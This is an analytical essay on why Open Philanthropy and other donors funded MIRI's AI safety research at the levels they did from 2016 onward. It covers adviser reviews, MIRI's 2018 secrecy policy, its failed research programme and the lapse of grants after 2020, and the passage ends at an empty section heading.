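The advisers generally did not think that solving the Agent Foundations problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought a solution would help but be hard to reach. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but called this conclusion particularly tentative.

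Soares guessed that two differences explained most of the gap between MIRI's research priorities and the advisers'. He wrote that he and the advisers agreed that people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems, but he expected that he was "much more pessimistic" than they were about making such systems safe without that understanding. He also thought that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first more easily than the advisers believed.

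If Soares was right, the funder's own view of the risk affected this decision, as the earlier calculation with 10% and 90% chances of failure would suggest. Soares's account suggests that pessimism helped lead MIRI to the agenda, so this may be part of a total penalty, though it would not be a direct one. But he also said that MIRI avoided problems the existing machine learning community was well placed to solve, because MIRI would contribute less there. A moderately worried group could have chosen strange problems for the same reason.

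In their written reviews, the advisers wrote less about how dangerous AI would be than about what it would be like. One expected future systems to rely on rules of thumb and use logic when it was useful, so he or she thought the obstacle in the reflection paper probably wouldn't arise. If it did, this adviser thought AI would probably take longer to arrive, making the problem less urgent. Another adviser was also sceptical of the obstacle but rated the paper about as promising as other safety research, because the case for it was stronger than usual if its assumptions held.

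Someone far more alarmed about AI than MIRI could still share the advisers' main doubt, which was about relevance. A person who expected deep learning to produce, within ten years, a superintelligence that would almost certainly kill everyone might see no use for a theory of ideal reasoning that nobody could apply to a neural network. So the advisers' doubt about relevance doesn't show that they were complacent about the risk.

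It may also have reflected the advisers' tastes. As MIRI noted, all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed more conventional machine learning research that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. They were comparing MIRI's agenda with one they had helped to write, and researchers tend to find their own problems important. Such overlap is normal in a field with so few experts, and MIRI mentioned it while praising Open Philanthropy's early grants. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics the longest, was generally the most optimistic of the four about MIRI's work.

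The two judgments also overlapped. For the final question on the form, the advisers had to give one overall comparison with other approaches, weighing the chance that the work was relevant and its importance if it was. The adviser who reviewed the asymptotic convergence paper rated it low on this question because it made too little technical contribution, which is a judgment about quality. Open Philanthropy then cited both limited progress and low relevance as its reasons for rejecting the larger grant, without saying how much each had counted.

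### Conduct and alarm

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on safety, for fear of being associated with MIRI. It mentioned unprofessional behaviour by some staff, and expected more harm of this kind. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with academia and that its staff, except for one recent recruit, had very little practical experience of machine learning.

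The write-up gives no examples of the off-putting communication, so readers can't tell whether it included plain statements that the risk was very high. This is the only place in the 2016 decision where Open Philanthropy could have been objecting to alarm about risk without saying so, although nothing in the text shows that it was.

Open Philanthropy explicitly counted MIRI's pessimism as a strength. It thought the field would benefit from some people focusing on how standard approaches could go wrong, and that MIRI might be especially suited to this. This argument supports a limited grant better than a large one, since a field can get much of the benefit of a dissenting view from one small group. Open Philanthropy did not draw that conclusion, but it would explain how a funder could sincerely value MIRI's pessimism and still not want to fund much more of it.

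### Why $500,000?

MIRI could have used the full $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy decided against. Its annual budget was about $2 million and it had roughly $2.5 million in reserve. Soares said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising only if MIRI could run on $3 million to $4 million a year with two years of reserves. Open Philanthropy listed room for more funding as a point in MIRI's favour, so a lack of need does not explain the smaller sum.

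Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for reasons other than its view of the research. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, and that few other funders would support such unusual work. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for its early work on value alignment. Part of the money compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy chose an amount close to what it expected to give good, though not the very best, academic researchers in the field, but said it did not value MIRI's research alone that highly.

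It said there was a strong chance of renewal after a year, followed by a more thorough reassessment a year later. To get money after that, MIRI would probably need at least one of the following:

- a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of Agent Foundations;
- impressive results from a new machine learning agenda, which MIRI had announced in May 2016;
- some other kind of positive impact.

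None of these conditions required MIRI to lower its estimate of the risk. MIRI might have had to persuade Open Philanthropy to raise its own estimate to meet the condition about relevance, but it could have met either of the others without discussing the probability of catastrophe.

### Dewey's estimates

Open Philanthropy had promised to say more about its view of the research, and in 2017 Dewey published an assessment of highly reliable agent design. He was speaking for himself, and warned that some of what he said was very likely mistaken. He put rough numbers on his doubts, so readers can see how much of his scepticism came from optimism about other safety methods.

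Dewey shared much of MIRI's worry. He agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about any advanced AI unless they had a description of what it was doing that made them confident it was safe. But he gave only about a 20% chance that MIRI's approach would significantly help people build safe systems if it matured and other safety research stayed small. He cut this to about 10% because he expected other research to make the approach less necessary, mainly research on training AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval.

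Dewey understood MIRI to think that other research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on agent design. A funder who agreed with MIRI about that, and with Dewey about everything else, would have put the agenda's chance of helping at about 20%. By Dewey's figures, his greater confidence in other research halved that chance to about 10%. That confidence might have reduced the agenda's value further, since a 10% chance of helping is worth more to someone who thinks catastrophe is otherwise nearly certain.

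The drop from certainty to 20% was much larger, and it came from doubts that greater concern about AI risk would not have removed. Dewey knew of no case where a complete mathematical theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design a real AI system or fix its problems. He also thought that more AI researchers would have taken up the approach if it were very promising.

Dewey took seriously the possible objection that researchers ignored MIRI's work on agent design because they disliked MIRI. He believed that professional philosophers had mostly overlooked a significant advance by MIRI in the philosophy of decision-making, for social reasons and because it was poorly communicated. But he doubted that this explained the response to agent design, because AI researchers had shown much more interest in other topics MIRI had proposed. One was corrigibility, or making an AI accept correction from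 its operators, on which researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing. A general aversion to MIRI's alarm about AI should have reduced interest in both topics, though it might have mattered less for corrigibility once a respected university group took it up.

Dewey also treated the optimism of MIRI's researchers as evidence for their approach. He considered them thoughtful people with a good record on AI risk, and said it would be wrong to give only a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was. This is the opposite of suspecting that a very high risk estimate shows bad judgment. He was keen to support some of the research and thought MIRI was about the right size for it, but was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand.

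Soares called Dewey's version of MIRI's argument a decent summary. He added that a serious flaw in a design for advanced AI would most likely produce a system that didn't work, rather than a catastrophe. He had earlier blamed himself for part of the disagreement. Midway through the 2016 review, Dewey's notes had shown that he came away with very different ideas from the ones Soares thought he had explained.

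### The 2017 increase

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than it had expected and raised it to $1.25 million a year. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) calls the grant by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. It also explains that Open Philanthropy aimed to cover only about half of MIRI's budget because it usually preferred not to exceed that share, so that grantees stayed independent and other donors stayed involved. A sceptic of MIRI had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. The sceptic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

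The main new evidence concerned logical induction, a method MIRI had by then written up for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It combines the two abilities that the earlier papers had achieved only separately. Open Philanthropy received a very positive review of it from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding by both the field and at least one close adviser. It had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

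Nothing on the grant page or in MIRI's announcement suggests that MIRI had become less alarmed about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy again counted its "distinctive perspectives" in its favour. The evidence about MIRI's research had changed, however, and the annual grant rose to two and a half times its previous level. That increase would be hard to explain if Open Philanthropy had directly penalised MIRI's alarm heavily enough to decide the outcome. A smaller penalty is still possible, since a less alarmed group with the same review might have received even more.

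Open Philanthropy's other reason was that it had made several more AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly. This explanation fits equally well with a funder that was unsure about an unusual research programme and one that was embarrassed by MIRI's alarm about AI risk, because grants to other groups would have made either association less noticeable.

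The favourable review is also harder to interpret than the unfavourable ones, most of which Open Philanthropy had published. When an academic asked how it had evaluated the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share it. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer only admired the mathematics or also shared MIRI's view that standard methods would probably fail. Open Philanthropy had asked its outside reviewers in 2016 to leave AI risk aside, but in 2017 it gave the reviewer's interest in AI safety as one reason to trust the review.

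## Did secrecy or a thin publication record cost MIRI funding?

Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI largely because of a result MIRI had written up. Thirteen months later, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Soares set out the policy in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) and called it "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

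The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including the technical details of a programme it had started in 2017. Developers train modern AI systems by automatic adjustment and often can't tell how the finished systems work. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start, and its researchers wrote software to test their ideas. They still published some of their theoretical work.

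### Why MIRI kept its results private

Soares worried that MIRI's research might speed up dangerous AI, because principles for making an AI pursue chosen goals might also help people build a more powerful one. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks how large a calculation's rounding errors could be, but doesn't make the calculation faster. Probability theory can't pick out the cats in a set of photographs, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of result it would get, so Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. Only someone who thinks powerful AI is dangerous would have this reason for secrecy.

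Greater alarm about AI doesn't always strengthen the case for secrecy, however. Soares wrote that if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how powerful it became, so the danger of publishing them would matter less. By his reasoning, someone who expected a catastrophe in three years would have less to fear from publication than someone who expected one in thirty. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AI came soon.

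He also wrote that secrecy helped researchers think. Several, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangerous uses they had not yet considered, and they reported that their brainstorming ranged further at closed retreats. They had been holding back because they were afraid of helping to build dangerous AI, so researchers who weren't alarmed would have had much less to gain from secrecy.

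Some of Soares's other reasons for secrecy did not depend on fear of AI. He thought people concentrate better when they aren't wondering how their work will look to outsiders, though he did not consider this a major reason on its own. He compared MIRI's policy to the "stealth mode" in which some companies start up. He also thought the research wasn't much use to anyone else yet. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and explaining half-formed ideas took time.

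MIRI's alarm about AI therefore probably explains much of its secrecy policy. If secrecy lost MIRI money, much of that loss would count towards the total penalty for alarm, but none of it would be a direct penalty, because a mathematics institute that hid its results would have given donors the same trouble even if it were calm about AI.

Soares listed fundraising among the policy's drawbacks, because prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting, and he thought MIRI would probably feel this drawback in full. Such drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less of a constraint, so MIRI could accept them. Past funding had therefore helped to cause the secrecy, which complicates any comparison between secretive and open organisations. If only well-funded groups can afford to hide their results, secretive groups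 will look well funded even if their secrecy puts donors off.

### Open Philanthropy's grants after the policy

Open Philanthropy recommended its next grant to MIRI about three months after the announcement. That April, MIRI (2019) reported that the grant was $2,112,500 over two years, and also reported $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a smaller funder. Open Philanthropy added about $540,000 in November 2019, a year into the policy. The $7,703,750 grant followed in 2020 and was the largest MIRI had ever received.

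MIRI calculated that the 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, or roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget. Open Philanthropy had aimed for about half in 2017. It was now funding a larger share of a much larger organisation, most of whose research was not public. Ben Delo was originally going to provide about $1.46 million of the 2020 grant, but Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him, and other funders made up the difference.

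These grants show that Open Philanthropy did not refuse on principle to fund secret research. Secrecy may still have cost MIRI funding. Open Philanthropy might have given more to an open MIRI with the same staff, or it may have been willing to wait only a few years for results. The second possibility would fit with the grants ending after 2020, but so would several other explanations.

The combined judgments of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the 2019 and 2020 amounts, and Open Philanthropy named the committee as the investigator of both grants.

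A grant set in this way can look generous to the public even when secrecy has greatly reduced it. Suppose five members favour grants of $0, $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million. The average is $3 million and the median is $2 million. The member who favours nothing objects only to the secrecy and would otherwise have favoured $5 million. Both the average and the median would then have been $4 million, so secrecy has cost the applicant $1 million if the funder uses the average, or $2 million if it uses the median.

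The committee did not write its own explanation. Somebody else wrote the grant pages, and the committee's members and MIRI's staff reviewed them. In 2020 Open Philanthropy again referred readers to its past write-ups for the pros and cons, but the detailed ones dated from 2016 and 2017, before the secrecy policy existed, so they could not have covered it. Perhaps the committee thought that secrecy made little difference, or perhaps its members disagreed about it and the two-paragraph page left the disagreement out. Open Philanthropy did not say on these pages whether any of the members had seen the private research.

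### Everyone else's money

MIRI's other donors had less opportunity to investigate, so secrecy is more likely to have deterred them. MIRI's published totals for 2018 and those in its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) show that these donors' contributions fell.

| Source of MIRI's income | 2018 | 2020, to 21 December |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1.4 million | $4.38 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | none reported | $0.9 million |
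| All other donors | about $3.7 million | about $1.1 million |
| Total | just over $5.1 million | about $6.4 million |

The drop of roughly 70% in giving by the other donors is consistent with secrecy deterring people who could not see the unpublished research, but there are other possible explanations. The 2018 figure included a single gift of $1.02 million from an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020. Donors could also see that Open Philanthropy was covering most of the budget, which would have been a good reason to give elsewhere even if MIRI had published everything.

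The number of donors had started to fall before MIRI announced the policy in the last six weeks of 2018. MIRI had 16% fewer donors that year than in 2017, mostly because there were fewer new ones. Four days after the announcement, it opened its annual fundraiser, which raised $946,981 from 345 donors with the help of several donation-matching schemes (MIRI, 2018). This passed the first target of $500,000 but missed the second of $1.2 million. Many regular supporters were clearly willing to trust MIRI, at least at first.

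The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had expected. MIRI gave no reason for the difference when it announced the grant, so the cause could have been secrecy or something unrelated, such as a smaller budget.

One longtime MIRI donor explained in public why secrecy had stopped them giving. The donor, a former MIRI summer fellow, published a long comparison of AI safety organisations every year to help other donors choose, mainly by judging each group's output against its budget. In the 2018 comparison, they called MIRI's new secrecy policy very awkward to deal with. They argued that funding anyone who claimed to be doing important secret work would let charlatans take advantage of donors, but refusing to fund secret work would give researchers a financial reason to publish dangerous ideas.

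The donor suggested that a group might also publish nothing because it had failed to produce anything worth publishing, enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or was doing something bad and didn't want to be caught. In 2019, the donor added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent enough to at least believe in the importance of their work, but that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless projects.

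At the end of the 2019 comparison, the donor wrote their decision in a simple cipher so readers could make up their own minds first. The donor still considered MIRI's past work groundbreaking and hard to replace, but could not "in good faith" give to MIRI that year because of the lack of disclosure. They added that MIRI already had quite a large budget.

This is the clearest case of secrecy costing MIRI a donation, though the amount is unknown. A dislike of alarm about AI probably doesn't explain the decision, because the donor called AI safety the most important issue facing mankind, accepted that some research might have to be secret, and doubted that anyone else was much better placed than MIRI to do it.

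A thin publication record bothered the same donor much less. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a very small group that studies threats to civilisation, had planned to expand in 2019 but published less. The donor still intended to give to it, in case the timing was just unlucky, and wanted to see much more the following year. The institute's budget was about $250,000, against MIRI's $6 million, which must have made patience easier. But the donor could also see what the institute had produced, and would be able to tell a year later whether its output had improved.

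Some readers thought the donor was asking too much. A researcher whom MIRI funded replied that donors could judge an organisation on its public output even if it also had private output. The researcher compared the private work to management overhead, a cost that doesn't show whether the organisation as a whole is worth the money. This rule is workable, but it would not have helped MIRI much. MIRI's spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to about $6 million in 2019 while most of its research was private, so each public result looked more expensive.

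Another reader doubted that openness had ever led to much checking of MIRI's work. Few academics had taken an interest in it when it was public, and the handful of outsiders who engaged with it mostly said they didn't see how it would succeed. Somebody then pointed out that the evaluation of logical induction was an exception, and that it had led to Open Philanthropy's larger grant in 2017. If the 2018 policy kept even one comparable result from a reviewer, it could have cost MIRI more funding than the loss of all the small donors who left.

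### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund supported MIRI both before and after MIRI adopted its secrecy policy. It gave MIRI $529,000 across two grants in 2018, and its next grant, in April 2019, was $50,000. Going by the amounts alone, the Fund seems to have penalized MIRI severely for hiding its research.

The Long-Term Future Fund's stated reason for keeping its grant small, by contrast, was that MIRI had less room for more funding. In the Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, the manager who recommended the grant called MIRI one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future, but thought an extra dollar would do less good there because MIRI's finances were solid. The manager was unsure about this, since the best teams might go on using money well long after the obvious funding gaps had closed.

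The manager didn't complain about secrecy, and had an unusual reason to tolerate it. MIRI's core staff had worked on AI safety when doing so brought neither money nor status, which the manager took as a strong sign of integrity. When MIRI did something strange for reasons the manager couldn't see, the manager still expected it to often be right. A donor who reasons like this doesn't need to read the research. But someone who met MIRI in 2019 had not watched it make those sacrifices, and would have had much less evidence for trusting it.

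Secrecy did come up a year later, when Helen Toner recommended a $100,000 grant to MIRI in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report. She called MIRI "a challenging organization to evaluate", partly because it had made much of its research non-public, for what she described as strategic reasons. Its public work was also hard to judge, because much of it didn't fit any existing discipline and its importance depended on guesses about how AI would develop. She still thought there was enough evidence of good work, citing the team's record, the quality of some recent hires, and the acceptance of one of MIRI's decision theory papers by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal.

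That paper is weaker evidence about the hidden research than it first appears. MIRI (2019) explained that the journal had accepted a lightly edited version of a paper presented at a workshop in 2017. Its acceptance showed that MIRI had people who could satisfy demanding reviewers, but not what those people had achieved in private since the workshop.

The same report included a $68,200 grant to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for work on nuclear weapons and AI arms control. A different manager recommended this grant, partly because the group published so regularly that everyone would soon know whether its research was good and whether to stop funding it. At least one of the Fund's managers therefore valued openness, but the Fund still gave more to MIRI, the more secretive organisation.

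By September the Fund had another reason not to support MIRI. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) report said the Fund planned to keep concentrating on small projects and individuals rather than large organisations. Ordinary donors can't easily find such projects, and big funders tend to overlook them. The whole round came to $394,200, about 5% of what MIRI spent that year. The Fund did make exceptions, giving $75,000 each in the same round to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and to AI Impacts, a research group that MIRI housed. But if the Fund gave MIRI itself nothing more, MIRI's size would be enough to explain why.

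The Fund also recommended $100,000 to Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, for a mathematical theory of how to make advanced AI safe. Her work was as abstract as anything MIRI worked on, but she published it. Kosoy suited the Fund both because she was an individual and because she had a public record, and MIRI no longer suited it on either count, so the grant can't show which factor mattered more.

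### Private work or little work?

If two institutes each publish three papers in a year, but one has thirty more that it keeps secret, a donor who sees only the published papers has to treat the institutes alike. The donor will then underfund the one with secret papers or overfund the other.

Even people inside MIRI had trouble separating its secrecy from its thin publication record. Scott Garrabrant, who led its theoretical research, had predicted how much progress its 2018 publications would represent in each of five areas. MIRI reported that when he scored them afterwards, three areas had fallen short of his predictions and two had matched them. But more of the year's research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It then stopped making such predictions because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

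Outsiders sometimes missed the work that MIRI did publish. MIRI considered infra-Bayesianism one of its two most interesting pieces of public research in 2020. This theory, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, is about how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. The donor who compared organisations each year read hundreds of papers but left infra-Bayesianism out of both the 2020 and 2021 comparisons. When a reader asked why, the donor agreed that it should perhaps have been included.

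A funder can tell the two institutes apart by asking to see their unpublished work, as Open Philanthropy did with logical induction in 2016. The donor behind the yearly comparisons proposed that major donors read the secret research and vouch for it to everyone else, and noted that if MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not disclosed it. This method works best for large funders with technical staff. Small donors would also have to trust the large funder's judgment of research, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had not thought much of MIRI's agenda when they could read it.

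References take less effort to check. In April 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $40,000 to Tushant Jha, a researcher with little public work, mostly because of strong recommendations and a few good conversations. MIRI could offer evidence of this kind. It had recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, and by the end of 2019 it had added eight researchers in two years. But good people sometimes join projects that fail, so references are better evidence of researchers' ability than of a project's progress.

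Secret research also becomes easier to judge over time, because a group with real results can release some of them later. In 2018 Soares said that he had solved the original version of a problem about AI systems that build successors to themselves, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". The paper was not among the main publications that MIRI listed for 2019 or 2020. He had already said that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers, so the delay was weak evidence that the result lacked substance.

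That left MIRI's own reports. At the end of 2019, MIRI quoted Soares as saying that progress on the new research had been "slower than expected" but steady, and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results by then. The donor gave this little weight because they thought such reports mostly reflect how keen an organisation is to sell itself. A reader objected that an organisation trying to sell itself would have written something more cheerful. The reader was also glad of the report, because without one they could imagine learning five years later that MIRI had long thought the research was doomed.

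They found out after one year, in December 2020, when MIRI published Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff were leaving, and others wanted to try to rescue the work.

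So the research had been private, and the people who knew it best thought it had also achieved too little. Their admission doesn't support the donor's darker suggestions, because a group that merely enjoyed having secrets, or was hiding something bad, would have had little reason to announce that the secrets were disappointing. But donors who had declined to fund research they couldn't see had avoided paying for a project that its leaders then gave up, and the admission gave outsiders no way to check which of Soares's three explanations was right.

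When Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI, several months before December 2020, the public knew only that MIRI's progress was slow. After that December, anyone considering another grant also had to take into account that MIRI had abandoned its main project and not yet chosen a new one. MIRI remained as alarmed about AI risk as before. Soares's disappointment with MIRI's own research had not made its leaders more hopeful about other groups' work, and they expected their next approach to differ greatly from those popular elsewhere.

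## Why did Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI end after 2020?

Neither Open Philanthropy nor MIRI appears to have explained publicly why no general-support grant followed the one in 2020. There seems to be no public record that MIRI applied for another or that Open Philanthropy refused one. Critics have claimed that MIRI could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but they haven't shown that MIRI asked for more.

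MIRI's statements suggest that it wasn't asking donors for much. In the December 2020 update that announced the failure of its main project, MIRI said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid. At the end of 2024, it wrote in a status update that it had no urgent need for funds. A reader complained that the update barely mentioned anything MIRI had done that year, and a member of MIRI's communications team agreed that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal in 2025.

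These remarks were for the general public. Large funders usually discuss renewals in private, so Open Philanthropy may have turned MIRI down without either of them mentioning it publicly, and MIRI would have had some reason to keep quiet if it hoped for money later. But MIRI did say in 2024 that it was unsure of its funding because it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its technical research in 2019 would also support work on communications and policy. It attributed this uncertainty to its change of strategy and to how much the world had changed, and didn't mention its estimate of the risk.

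### When was a renewal due?

The 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant covered 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy had usually given MIRI more money before the existing grant ran out. It added to the three-year 2017 grant after sixteen months and to the two-year 2019 grant after one year. The next grant could have come at any time from early 2021 to early 2022, so a cause that appeared only in 2023 can't explain why it didn't.

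| Possible cause | When it appeared | Could it explain the lack of a grant by early 2022? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's main research stalled | December 2020 | Yes |
| MIRI received very large gifts | May 2021 | Yes |
| MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic in public | late 2021, then April 2022 | Only if Open Philanthropy decided late |
| Open Philanthropy paused new commitments and raised its standards | late 2022 | No |
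| MIRI turned from research to communications and policy | 2023 | No |

The last two could still explain why Open Philanthropy didn't resume funding MIRI, since its reasons for that may differ from its reasons for letting the grants lapse.

### MIRI's money and its plans

In May 2021, a cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI digital tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, according to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4,378,159 that month. The two gifts came to about $20 million, compared with the $14.6 million that Open Philanthropy had given in all its general-support grants combined.

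MIRI couldn't spend all of this at once. The anonymous investor allowed it $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. That left some room for Open Philanthropy to keep contributing, but not much. MIRI's spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. If Open Philanthropy had kept covering about 60% of the budget, it would have paid roughly $3.2 million. With the investor's $2.5 million, MIRI would have had $5.7 million for the year, more than it spent, without using Buterin's gift or its reserves.

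MIRI could have used a larger sum if it had known what to do with it. Open Philanthropy had recommended the 2020 grant for "ongoing research and activities", but late that year MIRI began scaling back its technical research, and before the year ended its leaders had given up on the largest part of it. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for more promising plans, supported its older research on a smaller scale and debated other people working on the risk, according to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) by Malo Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive. A renewal request in early 2022 would therefore have been for money to look for a plan.

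The failed project didn't deter the anonymous investor or Buterin, who donated five months after MIRI announced the failure. But their gifts may reflect the cryptocurrency markets as much as anything MIRI did, since MIRI has noted that donors with cryptocurrency wealth tend to support it in boom years. Open Philanthropy had to compare MIRI with everything else it could fund.

The dates make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy caused MIRI to shrink by privately warning it not to expect a renewal. MIRI began to scale back while Open Philanthropy was still providing $4.38 million a year, and it spent least in the year after the record gifts arrived.

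MIRI said it hadn't needed to raise money for some time because it received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research. This is the nearest either organisation has come to explaining why the grants ended. Much of the 2020 support came from Open Philanthropy, so its largest grant to MIRI helped make another one unnecessary. At the end of 2024 MIRI projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years and about the minimum it likes to hold. It had expected to have less by then, but it spent less than planned and its investments did well.

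### Louder pessimism

If Open Philanthropy began to penalise MIRI for its alarm only after the 2020 grant, this could be because MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic in public. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he didn't see "a way out through hard work alone". On April Fools' Day 2022 he published a post that presented "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He argued that humanity was not going to survive, so people should work on helping it die with slightly more dignity.

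The date left readers unsure how literally to take him. Nearly two years later, a commenter on Bourgon's update called the earlier post a fake strategy update and MIRI's previous attitude a "resignation to death", then apologised for being nasty. Another participant found the earlier post needlessly confusing but not dishonest.

The money from Open Philanthropy's last grant to MIRI had run out by the time that post appeared, so the post can explain the lack of a new grant only if Open Philanthropy was still deciding that spring. Yudkowsky's remark in late 2021 came just early enough that it could have affected the decision. The timing is therefore compatible with Open Philanthropy having penalized MIRI for its alarm about AI risk, but MIRI's stalled research and the gifts it received fit the timing better, because both came well before the money ran out.

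Statements like these could also have lost MIRI a grant from a funder who didn't mind alarm and fully believed them. Yudkowsky was saying that he couldn't see how hard work, which would include MIRI's research, would prevent the catastrophe. A funder's pessimism about other people's methods makes an unusual agenda more attractive, but pessimism about the agenda itself can cancel that advantage. In the earlier example of two funders, an agenda with a 2% chance of working if standard methods failed was worth nine times as much to the pessimist, who gave standard methods a 90% chance of failing, as to the optimist. If the researchers themselves then announce that their agenda is close to hopeless, and the pessimist cuts the 2% to 0.1%, the agenda is worth 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09% to the pessimist, less than the 0.2% it was worth to the optimist.

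### Higher standards and a different kind of work

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and AI safety lost a large source of funding. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community while it decided how far to raise its funding bar, the minimum expected benefit per dollar it required of a grant. It still made some grants, mainly small or urgent ones that looked clearly good enough, and it lifted the pause within a few months.

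By then a renewal for MIRI was nearly a year overdue. The pause was also too short to explain the lack of grants in the years that followed, but the higher bar may help to explain it. Grants to MIRI had never been easy to justify. Even in 2017, when Open Philanthropy was most enthusiastic about one of MIRI's results, it remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall.

A higher bar can also make a small penalty decisive. Suppose a funder's staff would score a proposal at 10 but take off one point because the applicant's alarm about AI bothers them. The resulting 9 clears a bar of 8, so the deduction doesn't affect the decision. If the bar rises to 9.5, the proposal fails, although it would have passed without the deduction. Generous grants in earlier years therefore don't rule out a small direct penalty that began to matter only when money became scarcer.

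In 2023 MIRI changed the work that a grant would support. It adopted three objectives, policy, communications and research, and expected research to matter least. Its policy work aimed mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI had become less hopeful about a timely technical solution, while the public and policymakers were taking the danger more seriously than it had expected. Malo Bourgon described a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

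A funder could doubt this strategy without thinking MIRI too alarmed. Luke Muehlhauser recommended Open Philanthropy's grants in AI governance, the area closest to MIRI's new work. He wanted alarmed people to argue their case loudly, but he also made a relevance judgment in lukeprog's quick takes, calling public argument "a small portion of the needed work". He thought most of the concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes, on things like export controls and company safety policies.

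In a note attached to Bourgon's update, someone at MIRI also expressed personal disagreement with the new strategy, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They expected persuading scientists and decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than campaigning publicly with philosophical arguments.

### How much does the missing grant prove?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reader begins by thinking two explanations equally likely. Either Open Philanthropy had started to penalise MIRI's alarm, or it hadn't and MIRI simply had enough money. The reader judges that the chance of no grant was 90% in the first case and 80% in the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the penalty a probability of

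(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The missing grant raises the reader's estimate from 50% to only about 53%. The inputs are invented, but even if a penalty had made a grant impossible, raising the 90% to 100%, the estimate would be only 56%. A lapse that was likely anyway can't be strong evidence for any particular cause.

The 80% affects the result much more. If MIRI had been short of money and had offered a promising plan, its chance of receiving no grant even without a penalty might have been only 20%. The same gap in the list of awards would then have raised the probability of a penalty from 50% to 82%. People may cite MIRI's case more confidently because they picture an organisation in that position, but MIRI's position between 2021 and 2024 was nearly the opposite.

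The years from 2021 to 2025 shouldn't each be counted as separate evidence of the same strength, which would bring the probability to about 64%. The same gifts paid for several of those years, and the same lack of a plan covered at least two. Once MIRI had gone a year without needing a grant, a second year without one was hardly surprising.

### The first fundraiser in six years

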